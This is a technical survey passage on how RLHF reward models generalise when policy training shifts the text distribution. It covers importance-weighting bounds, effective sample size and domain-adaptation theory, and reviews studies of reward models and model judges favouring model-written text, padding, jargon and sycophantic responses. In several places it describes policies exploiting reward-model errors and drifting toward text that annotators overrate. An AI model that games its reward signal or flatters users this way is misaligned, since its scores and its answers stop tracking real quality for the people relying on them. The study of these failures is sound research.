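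$$L_\pi(\theta_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ L_\pi(\theta_{\text{new}}),$$

and the two sides typically match only before the first policy update. From then on, the reward model is generally an inconsistent estimate of the one that policy training needs, meaning that more data doesn't close the gap. The gradient that updates the policy inherits the problem, so unlimited comparisons and unlimited training may still not lead to the best policy. The argument loses its force if the class contains the true rule and the old data pins it down, because both sets of parameters then give the same predictions.

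To find the weight for a labelled pair, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model:

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The prompt's probability cancels out of the weight because the prompts come from the same pool, and the label's cancels because the labelling rule is fixed. If both responses have become 20 times as probable, the pair's weight is 20 × 20 = 400. If one has become 20 times as probable and the other one-twentieth as probable, the weight is 1. Computing the weight requires the probabilities from the model that wrote the responses, which developers often can't get for a public dataset written by many models.

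Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error of weighted training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that it finds from $N$ pairs satisfy

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-L_\pi(\theta_{\text{new}})\ \le\ 4M\,\mathfrak R_N+M\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pair weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak R_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the model class can fit random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so weighted training does converge to $\theta_{\text{new}}$.

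Both terms are also proportional to $M$. With 100,000 pairs, 95% confidence and scores between −2 and 2 (so the largest loss is about 4), the last term alone is about $0.035M$. At $M=20$ it reaches 0.69, the loss of a model that predicts 50% for every pair, so the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. A pair gets a weight of about 20 if each response is only 4.5 times as probable as before.

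Shimodaira recommends partial weighting for datasets of moderate size. Ackermann and colleagues use almost no weighting in their language-model experiments. They raise each density ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 485 million into a weight of 1.02. The convergence proof doesn't cover weights this close to uniform, so any improvement in those experiments needs another explanation.

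### How fast errors can multiply

A cap on the density ratio also limits how much worse an unchanged reward model can get. Suppose no response is more than $W$ times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Let $E$ be the set of responses to some prompt that the reward model badly misjudges. Then

$$P_\pi(E)=\sum_{y\in E}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\ \le\ W\,P_{\pi_0}(E),$$

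so the error rate on single responses grows at most $W$-fold. If the policy writes both responses in a pair, each contributes a factor of up to $W$, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs grows at most $W^2$-fold.

For best-of-n, $W$ is n. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its starting probability. In the earlier example of a flaw in 0.1% of responses, the bound for n = 64 is 6.4%, and the exact figure was 6.2%. The bound is nearly tight there because the reward model scores flawed responses above all others.

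At ordinary levels of pairwise accuracy, the cap is too loose to help. If a reward model orders 30% of the starting model's pairs wrongly, best-of-2 raises the cap to $4\times30\%=120\%$. A good score on held-out pairs therefore gives no guarantee about pairs from even a slightly optimised policy, unless errors on the old text are very rare.

Reinforcement learning leaves no useful bound $W$ on the density ratio. The ratio is always finite, as Ackermann and colleagues note, because a language model's softmax gives every token, and so every response, a positive probability. But it can be enormous because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so the largest ratio must be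 at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, $W$ is at least 22,000.

A small KL divergence doesn't keep $W$ small either. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) calculate that a response with probability $p$ under the policy can have a density ratio as large as about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/p}$. The policy from the last section that raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a density ratio of 10 million for that event.

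### How much data is left after weighting

Large weights also waste data, since a handful of examples ends up dominating the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. The weights average 1 over the old text, so the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]}=\frac{N}{\mathbb E_{\pi}[w]}.$$

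The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\log\mathbb E_\pi[w]\ge\mathbb E_\pi[\log w]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}}\ \le\ N\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, 100,000 single responses have an effective sample size of at most 4.5. A comparison contains two responses, and if the policy writes them independently, the divergence doubles to 20 nats. The effective sample size of 100,000 pairs is then at most 0.0002. A value below 1 means that the data almost certainly contains nothing like a typical pair from the policy, and weighting only amplifies the old pairs that come closest.

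For best-of-n, the density $nu^{n-1}$ from the last section gives an exact effective sample size, $N_{\text{eff}}=N(2n-1)/n^2$, or roughly $2N/n$. The table shows the effective sample size for 100,000 examples. The row at 3.8 nats corresponds to whichever of Stiennon and colleagues' three reinforcement-learning runs drifted least.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Single responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
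| Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 23,400 | 5,500 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 3,100 | 96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.8 | at most 2,240 | at most 50 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 | 390 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | at most 4.5 | at most 0.0002 |

The entries for reinforcement learning are upper limits, and the true values can be far smaller. The exact effective sample size is $N e^{-D_2}$, where $D_2$ is the order-2 Rényi divergence from the last section. For the policy that raises a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, the KL limit on the effective sample size is 86,000, but the true value is about 1.

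$N_{\text{eff}}$ can stay above 1 only if the KL divergence stays below $\log N$ for single responses, or half that for pairs. With 100,000 examples, the limits are 11.5 and 5.8 nats. Aouad and colleagues' limit on useful optimisation, though derived differently, also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise their limit by 2.3 nats but raise the limit for pairs here by only 1.15 nats, because weighting a comparison requires both of its responses to resemble the policy's.

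These figures apply to weighting whole texts. A reward model that generalises doesn't need to have seen nearly the same text in training. If quality depends on a few features of a response, the relevant shift is in the distribution of those features. Its KL divergence can't exceed that of the full text and is often much smaller. A tiny effective sample size therefore rules out correcting the reward model by importance weighting whole texts, but the model's scores could still be right.

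### The domain-adaptation bound

A different approach asks how far a model's error rate can rise without using density ratios. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal H$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda.$$

A reward model is such a classifier if it is used only to pick the better of two responses. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is its error rate on the old text, which can be estimated from held-out comparisons.

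Any two reward models in the class disagree on some share of response pairs, and that share can differ between the old text and the new. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest such difference for any two models in the class. If two models disagree on 10% of old pairs and 30% of new pairs, the divergence is at least 0.4. The bound includes half the divergence, so it rises by at least 0.2. Developers can estimate this term from unlabelled responses.

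The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on old and new text that any single model in the class can reach. In the length example, a positive constant misorders every new pair and a negative constant misorders every old pair, so $\lambda$ is 1. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels for the new text, which the developer doesn't have.

With $m$ unlabelled examples from each source, estimating the divergence adds

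$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is now the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many patterns of labels the class can fit. With $m=100{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$, very low for a neural network, this comes to about 2, while an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound is useful as a list of what can go wrong and has no numerical value for a modern reward model.

Better algorithms can't remove the need for $\lambda$. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that under covariate shift, neither a small divergence nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own to guarantee success without labels from the new source. In one of their examples, old and new inputs alternate along a line, with every old input labeled 0 and every new input labeled 1. The model class contains only threshold rules, which assign 1 to everything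 below some point and 0 to everything above it. No threshold separates the two sources well, so the divergence between them is small. Each source has a rule that fits it perfectly, but a rule learned from the old inputs is wrong on nearly all the new ones.

Covariate shift holds in this example only because no input occurs in both sources, so no input has conflicting labels. Language is similar, since a long response almost never occurs twice. Data can therefore almost never contradict the assumption of a fixed labelling rule, and the assumption helps little unless similar responses have similar labels. The same paper constructs tasks that look the same in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in another.

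### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, such as the internal state of a pretrained language model. Under this assumption, the reward model's reliability on new responses depends on coverage, meaning whether the training comparisons vary along the features on which the new responses differ.

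Plain training estimates the weights accurately in well-covered directions, but a policy that picks the highest score can still do badly because it favors responses the data covers poorly. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which such a policy falls short of the best by at least 0.1 points on average, however large the dataset. Suppose a response appears in only one comparison, against the best response available, and is truly 1 point worse. It has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, plain training gives it the highest score the model allows, and even a million comparisons between other responses won't correct this.

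Their remedy is pessimism, which means ranking policies by a cautious estimate of their score:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^{\top}\big(\bar\phi_\pi-v\big)-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda_0 I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $v$ is a reference point such as the most common feature vector in the data, and $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated weights. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the responses in each training pair differ along each feature, $\lambda_0$ is a small constant for numerical stability, and $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of comparisons $n$. The subtracted term is large in directions where the paired responses differ little. If one feature varies a tenth as much as another in the training pairs, moving the same distance along it incurs ten times the penalty, and it takes 100 times as many comparisons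 to reduce that penalty to the other feature's level.

With this correction, the policy's shortfall shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ as long as the data covers the best policy, even if it doesn't cover every policy that training might try. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. The result assumes fixed features and a true score that is linear in them, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting model is a practical substitute and that their analysis justifies it.

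Song and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty is strong enough for this, because the KL divergence can be small even when the density ratio is huge. Their guarantee requires only local coverage, meaning that a cap $C$ on the density ratio holds for every policy within some KL distance of the starting model. If the reward model's mean squared error on old text is $\varepsilon$, the policy's shortfall is at most of the order of $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. The proof is essentially the $W^2$ argument applied to squared errors. For scores between $-R$ and $R$, the relevant KL distance is $2R/\beta$, which is 80 nats when $R=2$ and $\beta=0.05$. To cover every policy within 80 nats, $C$ must be astronomically large, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful about a real training run.

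The theorem is more useful for comparing training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means a cap, for every possible policy, on how much more likely the policy makes a response than the training data does. Suppose there are three responses and the starting model writes only two of them. DPO's loss never involves the third, so nothing stops the policy from moving probability to it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would discourage that move, because it samples from the current policy.

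Song and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, to DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. The policy's KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose from 42% to 46% and from 44% to 51%, respectively. This supports the predicted direction. Each setting had three runs, with a spread of about 2.5 points between runs for the smaller model. All four policies had still diverged much too far for any of the density-ratio bounds to be informative. If their quality held up, the explanation must be features that carry over from old to new text, as in Zhu and colleagues' linear model.

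### When people can no longer judge the new text

All covariate-shift guarantees rely on a fixed labelling rule. Annotators' standards can change during a project, for instance if a flourish that impressed them in the first hundred responses annoys them in the next thousand. They may also keep the same standards but become unable to tell which response is better. An annotator who can check two short summaries against the original post may have to judge two 2,000-line programs by which has the clearer explanation.

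In the second case, the annotators' choices may still follow a fixed rule, but it no longer tracks quality. Let $a$ be the rule that annotators follow and $q$ the rule that always picks the truly better response. Error rates obey a triangle inequality, which Ben-David and colleagues also use in their proof:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h,q)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h,a)+\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(a,q).$$

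If a reward model disagrees with annotators on 5% of the new pairs, and annotators pick the worse response in 40% of those pairs, the reward model picks the worse response in between 35% and 45% of them. More comparisons from the same annotators, or perfect importance weights, can reduce only the 5% disagreement.

The label's probability canceled out of the pair weight because it was the same in the numerator and denominator. When the two probabilities differ, a full correction must also multiply the weight by their ratio. If annotators prefer response A 80% of the time but would prefer it only 20% of the time after careful checking, a pair labelled in favour of A needs an extra factor of $0.2/0.8=1/4$, and a pair labelled in favour of B needs a factor of $0.8/0.2=4$. The old labels and the models' probabilities aren't enough to calculate these factors, which require judgements from someone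 who can evaluate the new text.

*A theory of learning from different domains* allows the labelling rule to differ between sources, and one version of its bound has a separate term for the difference. Ben-David and colleagues expect that term to be small in practice. This is reasonable for their examples, such as spam filtering and part-of-speech tagging, where people can judge text from either source about equally well. The expectation is much less safe for a policy rewarded for whatever its annotators approve of, because it may drift towards text that they overrate.

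Experiments with a gold reward model leave out this gap between labels and true quality, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Ackermann and colleagues also ran a version with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, but it has the same limit because GPT-4.1 nano was both labeller and judge. Checking whether the labeller's judgement remains sound on the new text requires a more capable or better-informed judge.

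## Judging model-written text after training on human-written text

Covariate-shift theory gives conditions under which a reward model's performance carries over to new text, but only experiments can show how much performance drops in practice. One of the sharpest response shifts occurs when a reward model trained on pairs of human-written responses has to score responses written by a language model. The reward model can order pairs of model-written responses wrongly, which lowers its accuracy. It can also score all model-written text too high or too low, which its accuracy on those pairs doesn't reveal.

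### Early transfer tests

The first tests used models that are weak by current standards, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built comparisons from existing human-written text: 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ordered mostly by votes, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. They trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on a small number of pairs from another task.

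The first stage raised accuracy on the new tasks for models above about 1 billion parameters. It helped more with 500 pairs from the new task than with 5,000. Since every reward model had some training on the new task, the gains measure how quickly a model adapts and are weaker evidence of how well it would judge unfamiliar text without such training.

Learning from the comparisons alone transferred badly, and was typically worse than skipping the first stage. The first stage helped once the researchers also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair. They suspect that comparisons alone teach trivial cues, such as length and word frequency. Replacing rankings with plain labels of "good" and "bad" added another 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 pairs from the new task, possibly because the model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task uses a different one.

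In one variant, the team replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a model of about 3 billion parameters. This improved transfer to HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, and to a lesser extent to summary comparisons. It had no consistent effect on ethics questions written entirely by people. Exposure to model-written text may therefore help a reward model judge such text. But every wrong answer in HellaSwag is model-written, and the model's text was always labelled as worse in the new training pairs, so a reward model that had only learned to tell model-written text from human-written text would also have improved on HellaSwag.

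The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2022, pairs comments on the same post from 18 Reddit communities. As *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes and was not posted earlier than the other. Without the timing rule, older comments would win because more people had read them. Researchers also evaluate language models with SteamSHP, a reward model from the same Stanford group. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used it to measure how well its policies had learned Reddit users' preferences. The reliability of such an evaluation depends on how well SteamSHP judges text written by a model rather than by Reddit users.

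Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models trained on a mix of human-written and model-written summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The team also paired human-written reference summaries with copies that reversed the participants' roles, and the reward model scored the original higher in 97.2% of pairs. Both results are good, but neither isolates the effect of moving from human-written to model-written text, because the reward model had already seen many model-written summaries in training.

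### Training on forum votes, testing on chatbot answers

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *WorldPM*. They took 800,000 pairs of posts from each of three forums, labelled the post with more net votes as the better one, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on each set. One of their test sets consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The table shows these results beside those from 2020.

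| Training text | Test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human and model summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Summaries of news articles | 66.5% |
| Human and model summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Human summaries against copies with roles reversed | 97.2% |
| Reddit posts (2025) | Chatbot answers | 55.1% |
| Quora posts (2025) | Chatbot answers | 60.2% |
| Stack Exchange posts (2025) | Chatbot answers | 62.8% |
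| Mathematics posts from Stack Exchange (2025) | Chatbot answers | 62.9% |

The accuracy of 62.8% is better than it looks, because ArmoRM, an established open reward model, reached only 60.2% on the same test. Training on Stack Exchange rather than Reddit made a larger difference, raising accuracy by 7.7 percentage points even though people wrote the posts on both. Training on mathematics posts alone worked as well as training on all of Stack Exchange, so what the reward model learned from voters' choices between mathematical answers was evidently not specific to mathematics.

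Human-written pairs were still an inefficient source of training data for judging model-written text. When Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, whose responses are mostly model-written, it reached 63.3%. That figure includes an adjustment for length and formatting, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a few thousand comparisons of mostly model-written text can match several hundred thousand from a forum.

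Combining the two sources also helped. The researchers trained another reward model on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then fine-tuned it on HelpSteer2. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.9% on the chatbot votes, and from 78.9% to 86.6% on OffsetBias, a set of well-written but wrong or irrelevant responses.

The reward models became steadily better at spotting errors planted in responses as the researchers increased the forum data to 15 million pairs and the models to 72 billion parameters. But the loss on people's subjective choices soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose. The test labels may be part of the reason. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the results considerably on votes from Chatbot Arena and on labels from GPT-4, but hardly at all on the carefully controlled annotations in HelpSteer2.

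When a reward model is trained on Stack Exchange and tested on Chatbot Arena, the prompts and voters change along with the authors, so the switch from human-written to model-written text may account for only part of its errors. Measuring that part would require the same people to judge human and model responses to the same prompts.

### Higher scores for model-written text

A reward model can be accurate on pairs of model-written responses and still have a large bias in favour of model-written text. If it adds an undeserved bonus $b$ to everything a language model writes, the bonus cancels when both responses in a pair are model-written, like any constant added to every score for a prompt. The bonus remains when one response is human-written. With $b=1$, the reward model gives the model's response a 73% chance of being preferred to a human response of equal quality, when the correct figure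 is 50%. A fixed bonus would do no harm in policy training, where every response is model-written. But if the bonus comes from features such as length or lists, the policy can increase the bonus by exaggerating those features.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared reward model scores with human choices on text written by people and by models. They hired professional writers to compose near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. For each of the writers' prompts, they sampled 17 responses from their policies and kept the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so that the policies wouldn't benefit from best-of-17 selection. Crowdworkers then compared these responses with the writers' own. The comparison did not include prompts designed to expose the models' weaknesses.

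The crowdworkers preferred a policy trained to be helpful and harmless to the writers 56% of the time. For a policy trained only to be helpful, the figure was 51%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the gap in scores were the same on every prompt, these rates would justify gaps of only

$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44}\approx0.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{0.51}{0.49}\approx0.04.$$

The reward model typically scored both policies' responses higher than the writers'. Bai and colleagues warn that this may be largely because the policies overfit to the reward model. They also caution that many of the prompts were easy and unrealistic.

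The human writers' responses varied in quality. Asked to explain fracking, one writer admitted to not knowing exactly how it works, then gave two sentences about its harms. The policy described the process and the arguments on both sides, and the researchers thought its answer might simply be better. A higher score for model-written text can therefore be correct, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

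Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found a gap large enough to help detect model-written text. They measured it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a randomly chosen model-written text and a randomly chosen human-written one, this is the probability that the first scores higher, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(r_{\text{model}}>r_{\text{human}})+\tfrac12\,P(r_{\text{model}}=r_{\text{human}}).$$

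On creative writing, an existing 500-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with no special training in detection, separated GPT-4's text from human text with an AUROC of 92.8%. An AUROC of 50% means the score doesn't help to tell the two kinds of text apart, and 100% means every model-written text scores above every human-written one. AUROC also compares texts written for different prompts, whose scores have different zero points, so the model might separate responses to the same prompt better than this figure suggests.

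Creative writing was a favourable case. The AUROC averaged 79.0% across creative writing, news and biomedical text, which implies an average of about 72% for the last two. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the raw score caught only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts on average. Lee and colleagues also found a smaller gap on text by biology experts than on essays or stories. They suggest this is because preference training concentrates on common kinds of writing. The gap may also be smaller because the experts wrote better than the average contributor of an online story. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody judged the quality of the texts.

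Three newer reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, also scored model-written stories higher than human ones. Within one family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model separated the two more clearly than the 2-billion-parameter one. The finished ReMoDetect detector reached an average of 97.9% on GPT-4's text, but only after further training that taught it to score model text above human text. Only the lower figures, from reward models without that training, measure the bias or skill of an ordinary reward model.

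### Where people and model judges disagree

Only a comparison with human choices can show whether a gap in scores is deserved. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for general-purpose language models asked to choose between two items. Such judges are not reward models, but developers use both in place of human choices. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, using lists of features, and new abstracts for 100 scientific papers, using the full text. The judges then saw each original and its new version in both orders, and had to recommend a product or choose a paper for a literature review.

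Research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. They chose the model-written product descriptions 28% to 29% of the time, with no-preference cases included in the total. The table leaves those cases out, which makes the human figures comparable with the judge's. Its last column gives the difference in log-odds, which is on the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores.

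| Model-written text | Chosen by GPT-4 | Chosen by people | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 62% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 88% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% | 0.3 |
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 65% | 0.6 |

The people also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, so much of the judge's preference for them may have been justified. For product descriptions, the judge and the people had opposite preferences. The judge's excess preference was therefore 0.6 points for abstracts and 2.8 for product descriptions, and no single correction for authorship could remove both.

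Other judges also preferred GPT-4's text, so self-recognition alone does not explain GPT-4's preference for it. Mixtral-8x22B, from a different company, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 95% of the time. Qwen1.5-4B, a small model, chose them only 53% of the time, but it also tended to pick whichever option came first, which pulls the measured preference towards 50%.

The experiment's human data are limited. The 197 decisive choices about GPT-4's product descriptions give a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, and more if a few of the human assistants made most of the choices. The assistants were not real shoppers, and Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary. Still, sampling error alone can't explain a difference between 88% and 30%.

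Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, ran a much larger test on summaries. Nine language models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, made over 94,000 choices between human and model summaries of news and how-to articles. The researchers used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for 100-word summaries. They counted a choice only if the judge repeated it after they swapped the order of the two summaries.

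The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge preferred model summaries more strongly as the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases. The preference appeared even when a 1-billion-parameter model had written the summary. When the overlap was high, the judges mostly chose based on the order in which the summaries appeared.

This pattern would make sense if the judges were responding to a style that language models share, because a summary that copies more human phrasing has less of that style. But Fang and colleagues had no human raters, and human summaries are not always good. One of their two sources was a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article in that collection to its human-written summary, so a judge that rejects those summaries may be right.

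### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

If style drives the gap, changing a response's style should change its score even when the content stays the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

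The researchers had a language model rewrite each response to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, because rewriting introduces other changes that would have confounded the test. Since both versions had been rewritten, the feature was the main remaining difference between them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

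The researchers tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three proprietary models acting as judges. Across the five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The paper calls this miscalibration, but it measures disagreement about which response is better and has nothing to do with stated confidence. The rate varied widely between features:

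- **Structure:** Models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. They too often scored the version with more technical terms, or with many unspecific claims, above the plainer or more concrete one.
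- **Length:** Models favoured the padded version 60.1% of the time. The proprietary judges departed from people's choices more on length and vagueness than on the other features.
- **Sycophancy:** The proprietary judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, and people did so in about 50%. The reward models favoured it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them in 40.6% of pairs.

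The sycophancy result shows that a reward model and a group of people can pick a feature at the same average rate without having the same preferences. Both can choose the flattering response half the time and still disagree about which flattering responses are better.

The training data explains some of these biases. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. These tendencies are modest, and a feature can accompany good answers without making them good. In the controlled pairs, however, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models had apparently learned to give these features too much weight.

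A reward model can acquire such habits from human-written text alone. Wang and colleagues found that early in training on Stack Exchange pairs, the reward model was 82% accurate when voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% accurate when they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose slowly with more data, while the first stayed about the same. Throughout training, the reward model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did. If the reward model were used to score a chatbot that writes long, heavily formatted answers, the same habit would raise the scores of model-written text, even though none appeared in training.

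Older reward models had the same weakness. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The overall figure hid this gap of about 14 percentage points on pairs where the better summary was shorter.

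### Three explanations for the gap

Model-written text might score higher because it is better, because developers optimised the models that wrote it against similar scorers, or because reward models overvalue its surface style. These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes probably varies by task.

Better quality explains some of the gap. People preferred GPT-4's abstracts, and they slightly preferred responses from Bai and colleagues' policies over those from paid writers. But quality can't explain the gap for product descriptions, where people preferred the human text by more than two to one.

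Another experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the explanation that the policy was optimised against a similar scorer. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one of the two. The two reward models' average scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, so some of the late gain was specific to that reward model. The experiment can't detect errors that both halves share, because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied all the labels.

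OpenAI did not train GPT-4 against OpenAssistant's small reward model, so overfitting to that model's particular errors can't explain the gap in *ReMoDetect*. But the gap could arise if GPT-4 learned to satisfy preferences that many reward models share, such as a preference for surface style.

The evidence for style is the most direct, because Bharadwaj and colleagues changed stylistic features and observed the effect on scores. But their experiment did not include human-written responses, so it doesn't show how much these features contribute to the gap between human and model text.

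A reward model could also respond to authorship itself. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, provide some evidence against this. They fine-tuned a chat model on human-written answers and scored each text by the log ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original. This score ranked human answers above the original model's in essentially every held-out pair, but it hardly predicted which of two responses people preferred in three well-known preference datasets. Among responses of similar length, its agreement with the preference labels fell to chance or below.

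These human preference labels therefore do little to train a reward model to penalise text for sounding human. The change after controlling for length suggests that a reward model could learn a bias against human text indirectly, from features that differ between human and model writing. The datasets compare human responses with each other, or model responses with each other, so they don't show whether people would prefer a human response or a model response when given one of each.

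### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would collect human and model responses to the same prompts and have people compare them blind. It would then estimate the undeserved bonus $b$ from

$$P(\text{people choose the model's response})=\sigma\Big(a\,\big[r(x,y_{\text{model}})-r(x,y_{\text{human}})\big]-b\Big).$$

The factor $a$ corrects for scores that are too spread out or too compressed. Experimenters can estimate it from pairs in which both responses are model-written or both are human-written, because a fixed bonus for model-written text cancels in those pairs. Suppose $a=1$, the model's response always scores 1.5 points higher than the human's, and people choose it 60% of the time. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.4$ points, so the other 1.1 points are an undeserved bonus.

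To find the source of the bonus, the experimenters would split the preference data and train two reward models, A and B, preferably with different annotators and different underlying language models. They would optimise a policy against A only. They would then estimate $b$ for this policy and for its starting model, and repeat the estimate after matching the responses for length, structure and vocabulary. If a single explanation were responsible for the whole gap, the results would look like this:

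| Explanation | Starting model, scored by A | Policy, scored by A | Policy, scored by B | Policy, scored by A after matching style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model text is better | No bonus | No bonus | No bonus | No bonus |
| Policy exploits A's own errors | No bonus | Bonus | Little or no bonus | Bonus remains |
| Both reward models overvalue style | Bonus | Larger bonus | Similar bonus | Little or no bonus |

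In the worked example, if matching the style reduced the bonus from 1.1 to 0.3 points, style would account for about 0.8 points. If the remaining 0.3 points then disappeared when B scored the matched responses, they probably came from errors specific to A.

Matching style is the hardest step. A language model that restyles a human answer may also correct its mistakes, and the answer is then no longer purely human-written. Bharadwaj and colleagues' double rewrite would help, as would paying human editors to make the changes. People would also have to judge the matched pairs again, because the earlier choices apply to the original text. About 1,000 independent comparisons per condition would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, or roughly 0.13 on the scale of $b$ when people choose the model's response 60% of the time.

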